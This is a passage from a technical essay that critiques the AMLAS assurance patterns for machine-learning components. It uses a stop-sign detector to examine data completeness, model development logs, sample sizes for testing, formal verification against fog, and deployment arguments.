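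DR3 sets a minimum size for the boxes but no maximum, so a box around the entire image would satisfy it. The SMIRK team also sets a maximum, which is 10% more than the smallest possible size in any dimension. Even this could be too loose for the stop-sign detector. If the car infers distance from apparent size and the box is 10% too large, it would estimate that a sign 80 metres away is about 73 metres away, while SR3 allows an error of 1.2 metres. Tests would not reveal such an error if it were consistent and the test labels contained it too.

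Paterson and colleagues do not say how many boxes the team checked. If a checker finds no errors in 300 boxes chosen at random, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all boxes are wrong, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The labelling procedure also matters. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which three specialists labelled first by majority vote and then by settling their disagreements. The same model made 30% fewer errors with the second set of labels.

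As they stand, DR1 to DR5 do not support G3.2 because none of them deals with false detections, which SR2 limits. The data should therefore include frames without signs and frames with objects that resemble stop signs. The SMIRK team made a table that links each ML safety requirement to the data requirements that serve it. It links SMIRK's limit on false positives to a requirement for images of other objects. A similar table in [M] would have exposed this gap.

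### The size of the completeness requirement

DR5 refers to the table of conditions in MLR2, which has 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. DR5 covers only the "viable" ones, but Paterson and colleagues do not list the impossible ones. If the team decided that glare cannot occur in heavy fog, for example, it would remove 324 combinations and keep 1,404. Each exclusion needs a reason, because nobody will collect images for a combination wrongly ruled out.

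The number grows when the detector has to recognise many signs. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system that sorts road signs into 43 classes, with seven times of day, seven types of weather and eight levels of occlusion:

43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856

With the 2025 table of conditions, 43 classes would give 74,304 combinations.

A single image per combination would satisfy DR5 but would not be enough to measure performance. To be 95% confident that the detector finds stop signs at least 95% of the time in one combination of conditions, testers would need 59 independent images without a miss, because 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048. For all 1,728 combinations they would need 101,952 images, and several frames of the same sign would not count as independent.

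The evidence for DR5 is much weaker than the requirement. Paterson and colleagues show a table with one row per image and ticks for its level of conditions such as rain and fog, and they conclude that heavy rain is too rare. That conclusion is about a single setting, not a combination of settings. Four well-chosen images could include all 21 settings in the table while covering only four of the 1,728 combinations. The team could count combinations from the same ticks, but the paper does not report one.

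One compromise is to cover every pair of settings. The SMIRK team did this for its system tests, which reduced 2,430 possible scenarios with pedestrians to 25. The stop-sign example has 183 pairs. However, a data set could include every pair without ever combining fog, low light and a partly hidden sign, which Paterson and colleagues mention as a particularly difficult combination. Covering every set of three settings would mean 847 combinations, still about half of 1,728.

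Hawkins and colleagues accept that completeness is impossible for most practical systems, and they want developers to identify the gaps and explain why these do not undermine the model's safety. The completeness requirement could therefore be: "The development data include at least 20 images of stop signs for every combination of three settings in the table, except the combinations listed here with reasons." A real data set could meet this requirement, but not DR5. The 20 is illustrative, and the team would have to justify its own number in [M].

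A data set that covers the whole table can still omit conditions that the table doesn't list. The survey distinguishes inputs from normal operation, such as images from a camera with a fly on the lens, from those caused by faults, such as a cracked lens. The detector's table lists no faults. SMIRK's data requirements include examples of the effects of known failures.

Synthetic images can make the data more complete but somewhat less relevant. If nearly all the images of heavy rain are synthetic, the detector may learn to handle artificial raindrops but not real ones, and a test on more synthetic rain would not reveal this. According to *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, showing that synthetic data represent the real world rather than the quirks of a simulator is an open problem. The team should at least test the detector on some real images of heavy rain.

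### One set of requirements for three data sets

The pattern has a single set of data requirements, and Hawkins and colleagues expect all three data sets to meet it. The University of York's online guidance, *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data*, also says verification data should have the desired properties and satisfy the requirements. But Paterson and colleagues write that verification data do "not need to be balanced or complete" and will tend to over-represent difficult but realistic cases. If a developer follows this advice but keeps DR4 and DR5, G3.5 and G3.7 will be false for the verification data.

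The exemption is reasonable for balance but too broad for completeness. Testers look for failures, so they have reason to collect more foggy images than a car would normally encounter. But MLR2 applies in heavy fog, and testers cannot show that the detector satisfies this requirement if the verification data contains no heavy fog. Hawkins and colleagues themselves want the verification results to include an assessment of how completely the tests cover the listed conditions.

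Testers who over-represent difficult cases also have to interpret the scores differently. If condition c makes up a share w_c of the frames on the road, and the detector's recall in that condition is r_c, its recall on the road is

R = Σ w_c r_c

Suppose recall is 0.98 in clear weather and 0.80 in fog. If 5% of frames on the road are foggy, overall recall is 0.971, which is above the 95% in SR1. If half of the verification images are foggy, recall on those images is 0.89. Testers should therefore report recall separately for each condition and, if they need an overall figure, weight each condition by its share of frames on the road.

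Imrie and colleagues avoid the conflict in AMLAS-RL, their version for reinforcement learning, by replacing the three data sets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. They do this because a reinforcement-learning system generates its own data by acting. In their example, a simulated delivery vehicle has to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In 500 trials from random starting positions, it reached the goal 60.8% of the time and spent an average of 15.5 steps in unsafe zones. In 250 trials starting close to an obstacle, the figures were 57.6% and 23.5 steps. The drop in the success rate could be due to chance, but the time in unsafe zones rose by half, which would not have been visible from the random trials alone.

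A different ambiguity in the SMIRK safety case is whether "the data" means each data set or all of them together. The completeness requirement covers every type of pedestrian in the operating environment, and the simulator has eight pedestrian figures. The team put three in the development data, two in the internal test data and three in the verification data. The only child is in the verification data, so the three sets meet the requirement combined, but none meets it alone. The team separated the figures deliberately because the simulated images had little variety, and the split made the final test more demanding. The model still found 99.4% of the children within 80 metres. That is good evidence about the model, but the claim that the development data were complete was false.

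A developer can remove both problems by stating which data sets each requirement applies to. Relevance and accuracy requirements apply to all three data sets, but completeness and balance requirements need different wording for each set.

| Data set | Completeness | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Development [N] | A minimum number of images for each listed combination, with stated exceptions | A minimum number for each class and a limit on the ratio between the largest and smallest |
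| Internal test [O] | Every listed setting, with enough images to compare candidate models | Proportions similar to those expected on the road, or known well enough to correct for |
| Verification [P] | Every listed setting, plus combinations that experts consider difficult | No fixed proportions, but the team records them |

G3.3 would then have one branch for each data set. G3.2 would also need to add "and the requirements on the test and verification data are sufficient to expose a model that does not satisfy the ML safety requirements." The validity of the tests would then no longer depend on a claim about development.

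### Equal numbers and merged classes

The evidence for DR4 does not match the requirement, which is about each road sign in the Highway Code. Suppose the data include 1,000 images of most signs but only 200 of each of five wildlife warning signs. Merging the five into one class of 1,000 images makes the classes equal in size, but each of the five signs still has only 200 images.

Merging the classes is sensible for a detector whose safety requirements are about stop signs, but the detector can then no longer distinguish warnings about deer from warnings about wild horses. The team should record the merged class in the component description, [D], and check that no allocated requirement depends on the difference.

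It is also unclear why the numbers should be equal. Paterson and colleagues say elsewhere that balance requirements should ensure enough samples of each class to satisfy the ML safety requirements. None of SR1 to SR3 depends on having as many wildlife signs as stop signs. Discarding speed-limit signs to equalise the numbers could make the data less complete if the discarded images were among the few with heavy fog.

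Picardi and colleagues word a balance requirement more loosely in their 2020 paper, which calls for "sufficient samples" of pedestrians with bicycles. This is achievable but hard to check. Imrie and colleagues include a tolerance in their example, where a weather forecaster needs nearly equal numbers of samples from each month, allowing for the number of days in the month. A similar requirement for the detector could be: "The development data include at least 1,000 images of each class in [D], and no class has more than three times as many images as the smallest." The team would have to justify both numbers, and would probably set a higher minimum for stop signs.

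Even when classes are the same size, there can also be an imbalance within a class. If nearly all the stop sign images show clean, undamaged signs, the detector may have learned little about damaged ones. The survey considers such imbalances easy to detect, but lists their effects on a model and how to correct them as open problems.

Hawkins and colleagues allow imbalanced data if the team notes the imbalance and justifies it in the validation results [S]. But [S] would then be both evidence that the data meet the balance requirement and an explanation of why they do not. It would be better to change the requirement in [L] and justify the change in [M], where reviewers can judge whether the weaker requirement is still sufficient.

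### The model learning pattern

The top claim of the Stage 4 pattern, G4.1, is that the development of the learnt model is sufficient. Its context is the model [V]. Strategy S4.1 takes account of constraints such as cost and computing resources and has two claims below it.

The internal test claim, G4.2, is that the selected model satisfies the ML safety requirements on the internal test data. Its evidence is the internal test results, [X]. In justification J4.1, the developer explains why these results indicate that the model satisfies the requirements. The other claim, G4.3, is that the development approach is sufficient, and it rests on three further claims (neither version of the pattern has a G4.4):

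- **G4.5:** the type of model is appropriate for meeting the ML safety requirements.
- **G4.6:** the model parameters are appropriate for meeting them.
- **G4.7:** the development process is appropriate for meeting them.

The evidence for all three is the model development log, [U].

J4.1 matters most when a model only just passes. The delivery vehicle reached its goal in 60.2% of 1,000 internal test trials, against a requirement of 60%, and Imrie and colleagues took this as a sign that the model satisfied the requirement. A vehicle with a true success rate of 59% would score at least 60.2% in more than a fifth of such tests. For J4.1 to be sound, the developers would need to include a margin for this uncertainty or run more trials.

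Choosing among many models makes it more likely that one passes by chance. Suppose a detector has a true recall of 94% and the test set has 1,000 independent images of stop signs. The detector has about a 10% chance of scoring 95% or more. If developers test 20 such detectors, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one scores that high is almost 90%. Detectors trained on the same data make similar errors, so the real chance would be lower, but the best score is still likely to overstate true recall. This is why Picardi and colleagues no longer treat the internal test data as independent once those data have influenced development, and why verification needs a separate dataset.

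### Choosing and training the detector

Paterson and colleagues choose YOLO, a widely used family of neural networks for detecting objects, because others have used it successfully in autonomous driving. The log entry that supports G4.5 records this reason. Past success is a reason to try YOLO, but success on other roads with other requirements does not show that it suits this detector. The SMIRK team used a small version of YOLO after comparing published speed and accuracy figures, and then checked that it worked in their own simulator.

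To save time and computing power, Paterson and colleagues suggest starting with a network already trained to process images for an autonomous truck. The developers then continue training it on their own data, which is called transfer learning. The rationale is that trucks and cars encounter similar scenes, so the truck network's weights (the numbers a network learns) should be close to the ones the car needs.

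This creates a gap between the two patterns, because the images from the truck influenced the weights but are not part of the development data [N], so none of the claims about data apply to them. A camera on a truck may sit much higher than one on a car, so the images might fail DR1. Some of them could also be in the verification data, so the final test would no longer use only unseen images. The developers could apply the relevance and accuracy requirements to the truck's data too, or train a second detector from scratch and compare the two. The SMIRK team did not use pre-trained weights, so its safety case does not have this problem.

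Paterson and colleagues also propose mix-up, which blends pairs of training images. Blended images do not resemble anything a camera would record, so a strict reading of DR1 would forbid them. The team could limit DR1 to the images it collects and justify the blending in the log.

Training has a random element, so repeated runs produce different models. In the example, several candidates satisfy SR1 and SR2, and the developers choose one that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other candidate is better on one requirement without being worse on the other. Consider three candidates with invented scores:

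| Candidate | Misses, as a share of frames with a stop sign | False detections, as a share of all frames |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 0.8% |
| B | 4% | 0.3% |
| C | 4.5% | 0.6% |

B is better than C in both respects, so the developers can discard C. Both A and B are Pareto optimal, and choosing between them requires a judgement about harm. Let q be the share of frames that contain a stop sign, and let c_m and c_f be the harm from one missed frame and one false detection. A avoids 0.01q misses per frame compared with B, but adds 0.005 false detections. It is the safer choice only if

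0.01q × c_m > 0.005 × c_f, or c_m / c_f > 0.5 / q

If one frame in a hundred contains a stop sign, a missed frame must be more than 50 times as harmful as a false detection. If one in ten does, it must be more than 5 times as harmful. The best candidate therefore depends on how often stop signs appear on the roads, and Hawkins and colleagues note that the right trade-off may change between rural and urban areas. The calculation does not account for whether the misses occur in many consecutive frames.

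Comparing candidates only on SR1 and SR2 leaves out SR3, so the chosen detector could be the worst of them at locating signs. The comparison also does not establish G4.2, which is about the ML safety requirements. To support G4.2, [X] has to include the scores for MLR1 and MLR2.

### The development log as evidence

Developers of machine-learning models often work by trial and error, which Picardi and colleagues considered unacceptable for safety-related systems. They therefore introduced the development log, in which developers would record each change to the training process, the problem that prompted it and the reason for the choice. The log would help new team members learn from failed experiments and provide evidence that the developers had acted on problems such as overfitting, where a model fits its training data too closely and does poorly on new inputs.

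The log was first meant to show that the developers did certain things, but in AMLAS it is used to support the claims in G4.5 to G4.7 that their choices were appropriate. A log is good evidence of what the developers did and why if they wrote it at the time and included the failures. It can't show that their reasons were correct or that an untried option would have been worse.

The SMIRK log records, for example, that the developers set the confidence threshold at 0.448, a value chosen on part of the development data to meet the limit of 0.1% false positives per image. On the internal test data, the rate within 80 metres was 0.42%, mainly because the model misclassified cones and spheres as pedestrians. The only geometric shapes in the development data were cylinders. The log was accurate and the reasoning was sensible, but the threshold did not keep false positives within the limit on new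 objects. The component met the limit only with a second network that rejects unfamiliar images, which reduced the rate to 0.012%.

Other log entries record a choice without a reason. The SMIRK developers trained the model for 10 epochs (passes through the training data) with eight images per batch, but did not explain either number in the log. They also kept most of YOLO's default settings. These entries help someone repeat the training, but they hardly support a claim that the settings are appropriate.

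The wording of G4.6 adds to the difficulty. "Model parameters" usually means the learned weights, and SMIRK's detector has about 7.5 million of them, too many to justify individually in a log. Hawkins and colleagues describe parameters that developers tune, which suggests that they mean hyperparameters, the settings that control training. G4.6 would be clearer if it said "hyperparameters".

A detailed log can help reviewers find mistakes. Imrie and colleagues require the log to include the reward function, the formula that scores a reinforcement-learning system's performance. In their example, the reward at each step is R = r − c, where r rewards progress towards the goal and c is a penalty. But they give c as −10 for a collision, so the formula as printed rewards the vehicle for crashing by adding 10. The trained vehicle hit the obstacle in only 7.56% of internal tests, so the actual program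 probably had the correct sign. A reviewer could spot the error in a log, but would have to check the program to find out which formula the developers used.

G4.5, G4.6 and G4.7 all rest on the same log, although the diagram shows their evidence as three separate circles. If the developers wrote the log from memory after choosing a model, or left out unsuccessful runs, all three claims lose their support. Evidence from outside the log would strengthen each claim.

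| Claim | Log entry for the detector | Evidence that would strengthen the claim |
|---|---|---|
| G4.5, type of model | YOLO has worked in autonomous driving | Results for another type of detector trained on the same data |
| G4.6, parameters | The chosen training settings and the improvements they produced | Results from several runs with slightly different settings and random starting points |
| G4.7, process | Transfer from the truck, mix-up and the choice among candidates | Automatic records of every run, and a repeat of the training by someone outside the team |

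Repeating the training would not produce an identical model, because training is partly random. But if the new model scored about as well as the original, reviewers would have reason to believe that the log was complete and that the original score was not due to chance.

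## The verification pattern: testing and formal proof

The Stage 2 pattern ends in claims that the model meets each ML safety requirement, and the developer supports each claim with a separate copy of the Stage 5 pattern. The stop-sign detector needs one copy for MLR1, which requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90, and another for MLR2, which requires the same score across the table of conditions.

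### Independence and the choice of method

The top claim of each copy, G5.1, is that the model satisfies the requirement. It is supported partly by G5.2, the claim that the people who verify the model work independently of its development. The rest of the support comes through strategy S5.1, which leads to a testing claim, G5.3, and a formal verification claim, G5.4. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model has a stated property.

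Hawkins and colleagues label the fork under S5.1 "at-least-1", so the developer may use testing, formal proof or both, and may add other methods. Justification J5.1 gives the reasons for the combination. The pattern provides more support for some claims below the fork than for others.

| Claim | Content | Evidence in the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| G5.2 | Verification is independent of development | [AA] |
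| G5.5, under G5.3 | The test results show that the model satisfies the requirement | Test results in [Z] |
| G5.6, under G5.3 | The test platform is sufficiently representative of the operational platform | None in 2021 |
| G5.9, under G5.3 (2025 only) | The test data are sufficient to verify the intent of the requirement in the operating context | [AA] |
| G5.7, under G5.4 | The formal results prove that the specified properties hold in the model | Formal results in [Z] |
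| G5.8, under G5.4 | The formal model is sufficiently representative of the learnt model and its operating environment | None in 2021 |

The 2021 guidance explicitly leaves G5.6 and G5.8 undeveloped. These claims connect the verification work to the real car and road, so a developer who fills in only the blanks for which the pattern names evidence will omit that connection.

In the 2021 AMLAS guidance, artefact [AA] is a verification log, where testers record which tests they ran and why, and how they kept the verification data from the developers. Hawkins and colleagues want verification to be more independent of development for more critical models, which could mean using data from different hospitals or engineers from a separate organisation. Developers who can see the verification images may improve the model's results on those images without improving the model in general.

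When the data are video, a team should divide them by location, so that no individual sign appears in both the development and verification sets. If the team instead shuffles all its frames and sets aside one in ten for verification, the two sets will share no files, but most of the verification frames will have a near-duplicate in the development data, taken a thirtieth of a second earlier or later.

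In the 2025 version, Paterson and colleagues rename [AA] "verification data justification" and place it under both G5.2 and the new claim G5.9. The 2021 log was also meant to justify the test data, but no claim on the diagram depended on that justification. Adding G5.9 is an improvement, because the data pattern has no claim that the test data would expose a bad model. The new name suits G5.2 less well, since reasons for choosing certain images do not show that the developers never saw those images. The text of the 2025 paper still mentions a verification log, which developers should keep and cite under G5.2.

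### The testing branch

Paterson and colleagues instantiate G5.9 for the detector by adding verification images at the extremes of each condition and for combinations of conditions that are hard for human drivers or earlier autonomous systems. Where they cannot get real images, they alter existing ones. This explains which images the testers chose, but not how many they need.

As an example of test evidence, Hawkins and colleagues give DeepXplore, a tool that measures how many of a network's neurons respond to the test images. They acknowledge that this is not strictly analogous to coverage measures for ordinary software. A set of images could activate every neuron without including any heavy rain, so neuron coverage would be weak support for MLR2.

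G5.6 matters most when the tests do not run on the target system. Testers might run the detector on a workstation, using stored images that the car's software has not corrected for uneven light. As evidence for G5.6, they could run the same camera recordings through both the test set-up and the car's own software and compare the resulting boxes. Tests on the deployed hardware come in Stage 6.

### How many trials the test results need

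The blank for test results in G5.5 does not show how many images the testers used. The calculations in this section are original and do not appear in either version of AMLAS. They use the rates in SR1 and SR2 rather than mean average precision, which is not a simple count of successes and failures.

Suppose a detector misses a share p of stop signs, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no misses in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If testers see none, they can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below p, provided that

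(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For the 5% miss rate in SR1, this gives n ≥ 58.4, which rounds up to the 59 trials already used for the completeness requirement. For the 1% false-detection rate in SR2, it gives n ≥ 298.1, which rounds up to 299 trials. If one trial fails, the required numbers rise to 93 and 473.

These are minimums, and a good detector will often fail such short tests. A detector with a true miss rate of 3% comfortably meets SR1 but has only a 17% chance of completing 59 trials without a miss. To give it about a 90% chance of passing, the testers would need to run roughly 900 trials and allow up to 33 misses.

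Counting each video frame as a separate test can be misleading, because a short clip contains enough frames to reach these numbers. At 30 frames per second, 59 frames last about two seconds and 299 frames last about ten. Successive frames show the same sign, with the same dirt, behind the same branch and in the same light. If the detector misses the sign in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next, so the second frame adds little information.

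A common approximation from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If testers have N frames in total, with m frames of each sign, the number of independent trials they are worth is about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between results for two frames of the same sign. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if the detector always gets either all the frames right or all of them wrong. If ρ is 0.5, the 160 frames that a car at 15 metres per second records over the last 80 metres are worth about two independent trials, and the testers need 30 different signs, or 4,800 frames, to match 59 trials.

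The cautious approach is to count each sign as one trial. The testers then need 59 different signs and a definition of a missed sign, such as one that the detector misses in more than half of the frames that show it. False detections also come in runs of consecutive frames, so for SR2 the testers should look for 299 separate stretches of road rather than 299 frames.

MLR2 needs more signs because it covers 21 settings. To be 95% confident about all of them together, testers can divide the permitted 5% chance of error by 21, which raises the number of signs per setting from 59 to 118. Each image has one setting for each of the six features, and no feature has more than four settings, so a well-planned set of 4 × 118 = 472 signs could be enough, but only if the detector misses none of them. The result would cover each setting separately, not combinations such as fog and darkness.

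The confidence figure is also valid only for a random sample of the signs cars will encounter, so it does not hold for a verification set weighted towards difficult cases. Repeated verification attempts weaken the evidence too, just as choosing among many candidates inflates an internal test score. The log should therefore include failed attempts, because the finished diagram does not show them.

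### The formal branch and the fog example

A test checks one input at a time, whereas a proof can cover every input in a defined region, even if there are infinitely many. A verification tool translates the network into mathematical constraints and adds the condition that some input in the region produces a wrong answer. If the constraints have no solution, the network is right throughout the region. Any solution is a counterexample that engineers can examine.

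Many such proofs cover small changes to individual pixels, which have little connection with weather. Hawkins and colleagues point out that knowing a network tolerates pixel changes of up to 0.06 does little to inform anyone about its performance in rain. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, therefore proposed verifying image classifiers against haze, blur and changes in contrast. Their tool, also called DeepCert, adds haze by mixing every pixel x with a fog colour C:

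x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

When the haze level ε is 0, the image is unchanged, and when it is 1, the image is a solid block of colour. For one image of a speed-limit sign, two networks tolerated the same amount of pixel change, 0.002, but one gave the right answer up to a haze level of 0.451 and the other only up to 0.225.

In test mode, DeepCert checks single values of the haze level ε, repeatedly halving the interval between a value where the classifier is right and one where it is wrong. In formal mode, it uses the Marabou solver to check whether any ε between 0 and a limit p makes a wrong class score at least as high as the right one. If there is no such ε, the classifier is correct at every haze level up to p.

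The two modes agreed on all 30 images of speed-limit signs that the team checked formally. But for one image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, testing found no failure below ε = 0.365, while the solver found one at 0.0723. The network was wrong at 0.0723, 0.10 and 0.15, right at 0.18 and 0.20, and wrong at 0.365. The halving search had skipped the earlier failures. This is a good argument for formal verification, but weaker than it appears, because a simple scan in steps of 0.05 would also have found the failure at 0.10.

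Paterson and colleagues use DeepCert to fill the formal branch for the stop-sign detector, aiming to show that it spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a highly competent human driver. An illustrative plot, not based on a real detector, shows that mean average precision falls as the perturbation size ε rises, and that the detector violates MLR1 above ε = 0.5. They write that if normal driving never involves a perturbation that large, the developer may argue that the detector meets its robustness requirements.

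Each point on the plotted curve is a score over the whole test set at one fog level, which testers can calculate without a proof. The proof applies to individual images. Paterson and colleagues describe it as showing that no sample in the verification set is misclassified at any level below ε, which is a much stricter condition than a score of 0.90. In the DeepCert experiments, the limits for six images with one network were 0.451, 0.592, 0.623, 0.760, 0.764 and 0.830. At ε = 0.5 the network still classifies five of the six correctly, but a guarantee for all six can extend only to 0.451.

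Proofs about single images could still support MLR1. Suppose the verification set has 1,000 frames with one stop sign each. A tool proves that, at every fog level up to 0.5, the detector keeps a correct box around the sign in 900 of the frames and draws no false boxes in any of the 1,000. Average precision is then at least 0.90 throughout that range. But DeepCert only verifies image classifiers, which do not draw boxes, so it cannot provide these proofs. For boxes, Paterson and colleagues refer to a method by Raviv, Elboher and colleagues (2024), which can prove that small variations in an image do not cause a missed detection.

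Even if every proof succeeds, the results cover only the images that were checked. Extending them to other signs requires the same statistics as testing. If 59 randomly chosen signs all pass the proof up to ε = 0.5, the team can be 95% confident that at least 95% of similar signs would pass too. G5.9, the claim that there were enough samples, appears only in the testing branch, so a developer who relies on proofs alone never has to make it. Repeating the claim under G5.4 would be sensible.

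### From the haze formula to real fog

Two elements of the pattern are needed to link the formal proof to the network's behaviour on the road. In justification J5.2, the developer explains why the formally specified properties sufficiently represent the requirement's intent. Claim G5.8 is that the formal model adequately represents both the network and its environment.

| Element | Gap in the fog example | What could fill it |
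|---|---|---|
| J5.2 | DeepCert checks the class of an image, but MLR1 grades boxes | A property that covers both missed signs and false boxes |
| J5.2 | MLR2 gives fog levels only as none, low, medium and high | A measured visibility for each level, with the matching ε |
| G5.8 | The formula applies the same haze to every pixel | Photographs of the same signs in clear air and in fog, with the detector's results on both |
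| G5.8 | The tool analyses an idealised version of the network | A comparison with the program that runs in the car |

The property in J5.2 has to exclude false detections because a network can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Paterson, Wu and colleagues found that their two most accurate speed-sign networks assigned a solid block of fog colour to one particular class, so signs in that class seemed almost immune to haze. Similarly, a detector that reports a stop sign whenever there is thick fog would do very well in a test of whether fog makes it miss signs.

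The developer must also say what ε = 0.5 means on a road. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and Koschmieder's law, a standard approximation, gives

ε = 1 − e^(−3d/V)

where d is the distance to the object and V is the visibility, the distance at which contrast falls to about 5%. By this formula, an ε of 0.5 for a sign 80 metres away corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres. If visibility drops to 100 metres, ε at 80 metres is about 0.91, and it falls below 0.5 only when the car is within 23 metres of the sign. SR1 requires detection from 80 metres, so the result in the plot would not support it in thick fog. (This is an original calculation, and it assumes that pixel values are proportional to the light reaching the camera.)

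Fog can also scatter the light from headlamps and leave droplets on the lens, and the haze formula includes neither effect. The car's software evens out the light before the detector receives the frame, so adding haze to an already processed frame may not give the same image as processing a foggy one. Photographs from the car's own camera would reveal most of these differences. If the detector misses many more signs in real fog than in the matching synthetic haze, G5.8 is false, and the proof provides little evidence about driving in fog.

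The comparison with a highly competent human driver needs its own evidence. Neither MLR1 nor MLR2 mentions human performance, and the plot has no curve for it. The developer would have to measure how well people spot stop signs in the same images, or remove the comparison from the argument.

### How far formal verification scales to object detectors

Paterson and colleagues (2025) wrote that formal methods did not yet scale to the size of networks in many industrial applications. The best recent evidence comes from an annual contest in which verification tools try to prove or disprove properties of neural networks within a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools.

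| Task in the 2026 contest | Best result by one tool |
|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, with five inputs | 139 properties proved and 47 disproved, out of 186 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | All 18 properties proved |
| Reduced version of the YOLOv2 object detector | 66 of 72 properties proved |
| Classifiers for German traffic signs | None of 45 properties proved, 36 disproved |

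The difficulty of formal proof can depend as much on how far an input may vary, and how the developers trained the network, as on the number of parameters. VGG-16 has about 18 times as many parameters as SMIRK's pedestrian detector, yet the best tool proved every property in the task, though some of those properties allow changes to only a single pixel.

The YOLOv2 result is the most relevant to the stop-sign detector, and 92% is impressive for a network that draws boxes. But the benchmark uses a much smaller network in place of the main part of the detector, and its images are only 52 pixels wide. A stop sign 80 metres away that is nine pixels wide in a 1,920-pixel-wide frame would be about a quarter of a pixel wide in these images. A property counts as proved if at least one box still predicts the same object with enough confidence. This corresponds to SR1, but it does not rule out the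 false boxes that SR2 limits.

The traffic-sign classifiers have a simplified design in which most weights can only be +1 or −1. Two of the three are more than 95% accurate on German signs, but the tools found counterexamples to most of the properties and could not prove any of them. Each counterexample is useful to developers as an image they can study, but under G5.7 it also shows that the claim is false for that property.

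Proofs about realistic changes also remain narrow. Another task in the contest covers movements of a camera in a room, and the best tools proved 93 of its 100 properties. But the movements are tiny. Ladner and colleagues give examples of a hundredth of a millimetre and a quarter of a thousandth of a degree, whereas a car travelling at 15 metres per second moves half a metre between frames.

According to *LipSSD* (2026), formal verification of object detectors is still limited in scope and not yet applicable to large detection models and datasets. *VerifIoU* (2024) describes a method for proving that the predicted box around an airport runway keeps enough overlap with the true box when the image changes slightly. Such a proof is closer to SR3 than a proof about classes would be. The method handles a single box, and the paper leaves YOLO and non-maximum suppression, the step in which a detector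 discards duplicate boxes, to future work.

The formal branch works best for networks like the aircraft ones. Their five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, so an engineer can state a property directly in terms of how the aircraft are flying. This makes J5.2 much easier to write than it would be for a network whose input is an image with thousands of pixels. For the stop-sign detector, the developer should use J5.1 to present proofs as a supplement to testing, because the formal branch alone would give little support for G5.1.

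When a tool does report a proof, G5.7 depends on the tool being correct. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 contest gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The winner had one such answer and the fourth-placed tool had 94, although the count includes missing counterexamples as well as wrong answers. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports errors in the design and implementation of earlier programs for certifying robustness. In response, it presents a formally verified certifier for a simple type of network.

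Rounding is another problem, and it affects G5.8. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds at every step, so a network can behave differently from its mathematical description when two classes have almost equal scores. The contest's organisers fixed the software version and processor type to make these borderline cases reproducible, but they acknowledge that this does not determine which answer is right.

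The detector's developer could strengthen [Z] by running two unrelated tools on the same properties and requiring a safety margin between the scores. A better solution would be a tool that writes out its proof for a separate, simpler program to check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal for the contest.

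## The deployment pattern and its 2025 revision

A detector that passes verification on a workstation may behave differently on the car's computer, where it processes live camera images and a decision component acts on its bounding boxes. The Stage 6 pattern provides the argument that the ML component still meets its allocated safety requirements after engineers install it in the system. The 2021 and 2025 versions of the pattern have the same top claim, G6.1, but differ in almost everything beneath it.

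### The 2021 pattern

G6.1 is the claim that the deployed component satisfies the allocated system safety requirements. Strategy S6.1 divides it into a claim about integration (G6.2) and a claim about operation (G6.3).

G6.2 is the claim that the integrated component satisfies the requirements in every defined operating scenario. The scenarios, artefact [EE], are imagined sequences of events, such as a car crossing a roundabout or stopping at a red light. In justification J6.1, the developer explains why the chosen scenarios represent the situations that matter. Two claims support G6.2: the integration test results, [FF], show that the component satisfies the requirements (G6.4), and any simulations are sufficiently representative of the real system (G6.5).

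Hawkins and colleagues include G6.5 because developers often test autonomous systems in simulators, many of which omit effects such as reflections in a laser scanner's readings. They prefer tests on the real system, or hardware-in-the-loop tests, where the real computer receives inputs from a simulated environment. They also suggest shadow deployment, in which the new system runs in real conditions while an established one remains in use.

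G6.3 is the claim that the component continues to satisfy the requirements throughout operation. Two claims, G6.6 and G6.7, support it. G6.7 is about how the component performs in service, and the pattern names no evidence for it. G6.6 is that the surrounding system is designed to stay safe when the component makes mistakes. The context for G6.6 is the erroneous behaviour log, [DD], where developers record the wrong outputs they expect from the model, as well as faulty inputs from sensors or attackers. Justification J6.2 explains why this log is considered sufficient. G6.6 rests on G6.8, that the system has enough monitoring to notice errors and violated assumptions, and G6.9, that it responds acceptably when it notices them.

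Hawkins and colleagues illustrate tolerance of errors with a pedestrian detector that is required to be 80% accurate but cannot achieve this in every frame. The car compensates by going with the majority of a series of frames. If a detector is right in 80% of frames, the series has five frames and errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.94

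(The calculation is original.) Voting does not help with pedestrians that the detector misses in every frame, so the log has to record both how often errors occur and how they cluster.

The 2021 pattern has a broad scope but includes little evidence. None of its elements is numbered as a solution, and even the integration test results have the label C6.2, a context label.

### The 2025 pattern

In the 2025 version, Paterson and colleagues change S6.1 to an argument over testing and monitoring, with three claims beneath it:

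- **G6.2:** differences between the assumed and actual hardware or software do not compromise the allocated requirements. The contexts are the deployment assumptions log, [DD], and the platform specification, [EE]. The evidence is a deployment validation report, [FF].
- **G6.3:** integration testing demonstrates that the deployment is sufficient. It rests on G6.5, that the tests are sufficient to ensure that the assumptions about the target system hold, and G6.6, that the component passes them. The evidence is the test plan, [GG], for G6.5 and the test results, [HH], for G6.6.
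- **G6.4:** a through-life assurance process will acceptably manage any violation of the deployment assumptions during operation. The context is [DD] again, and the pattern names no evidence.

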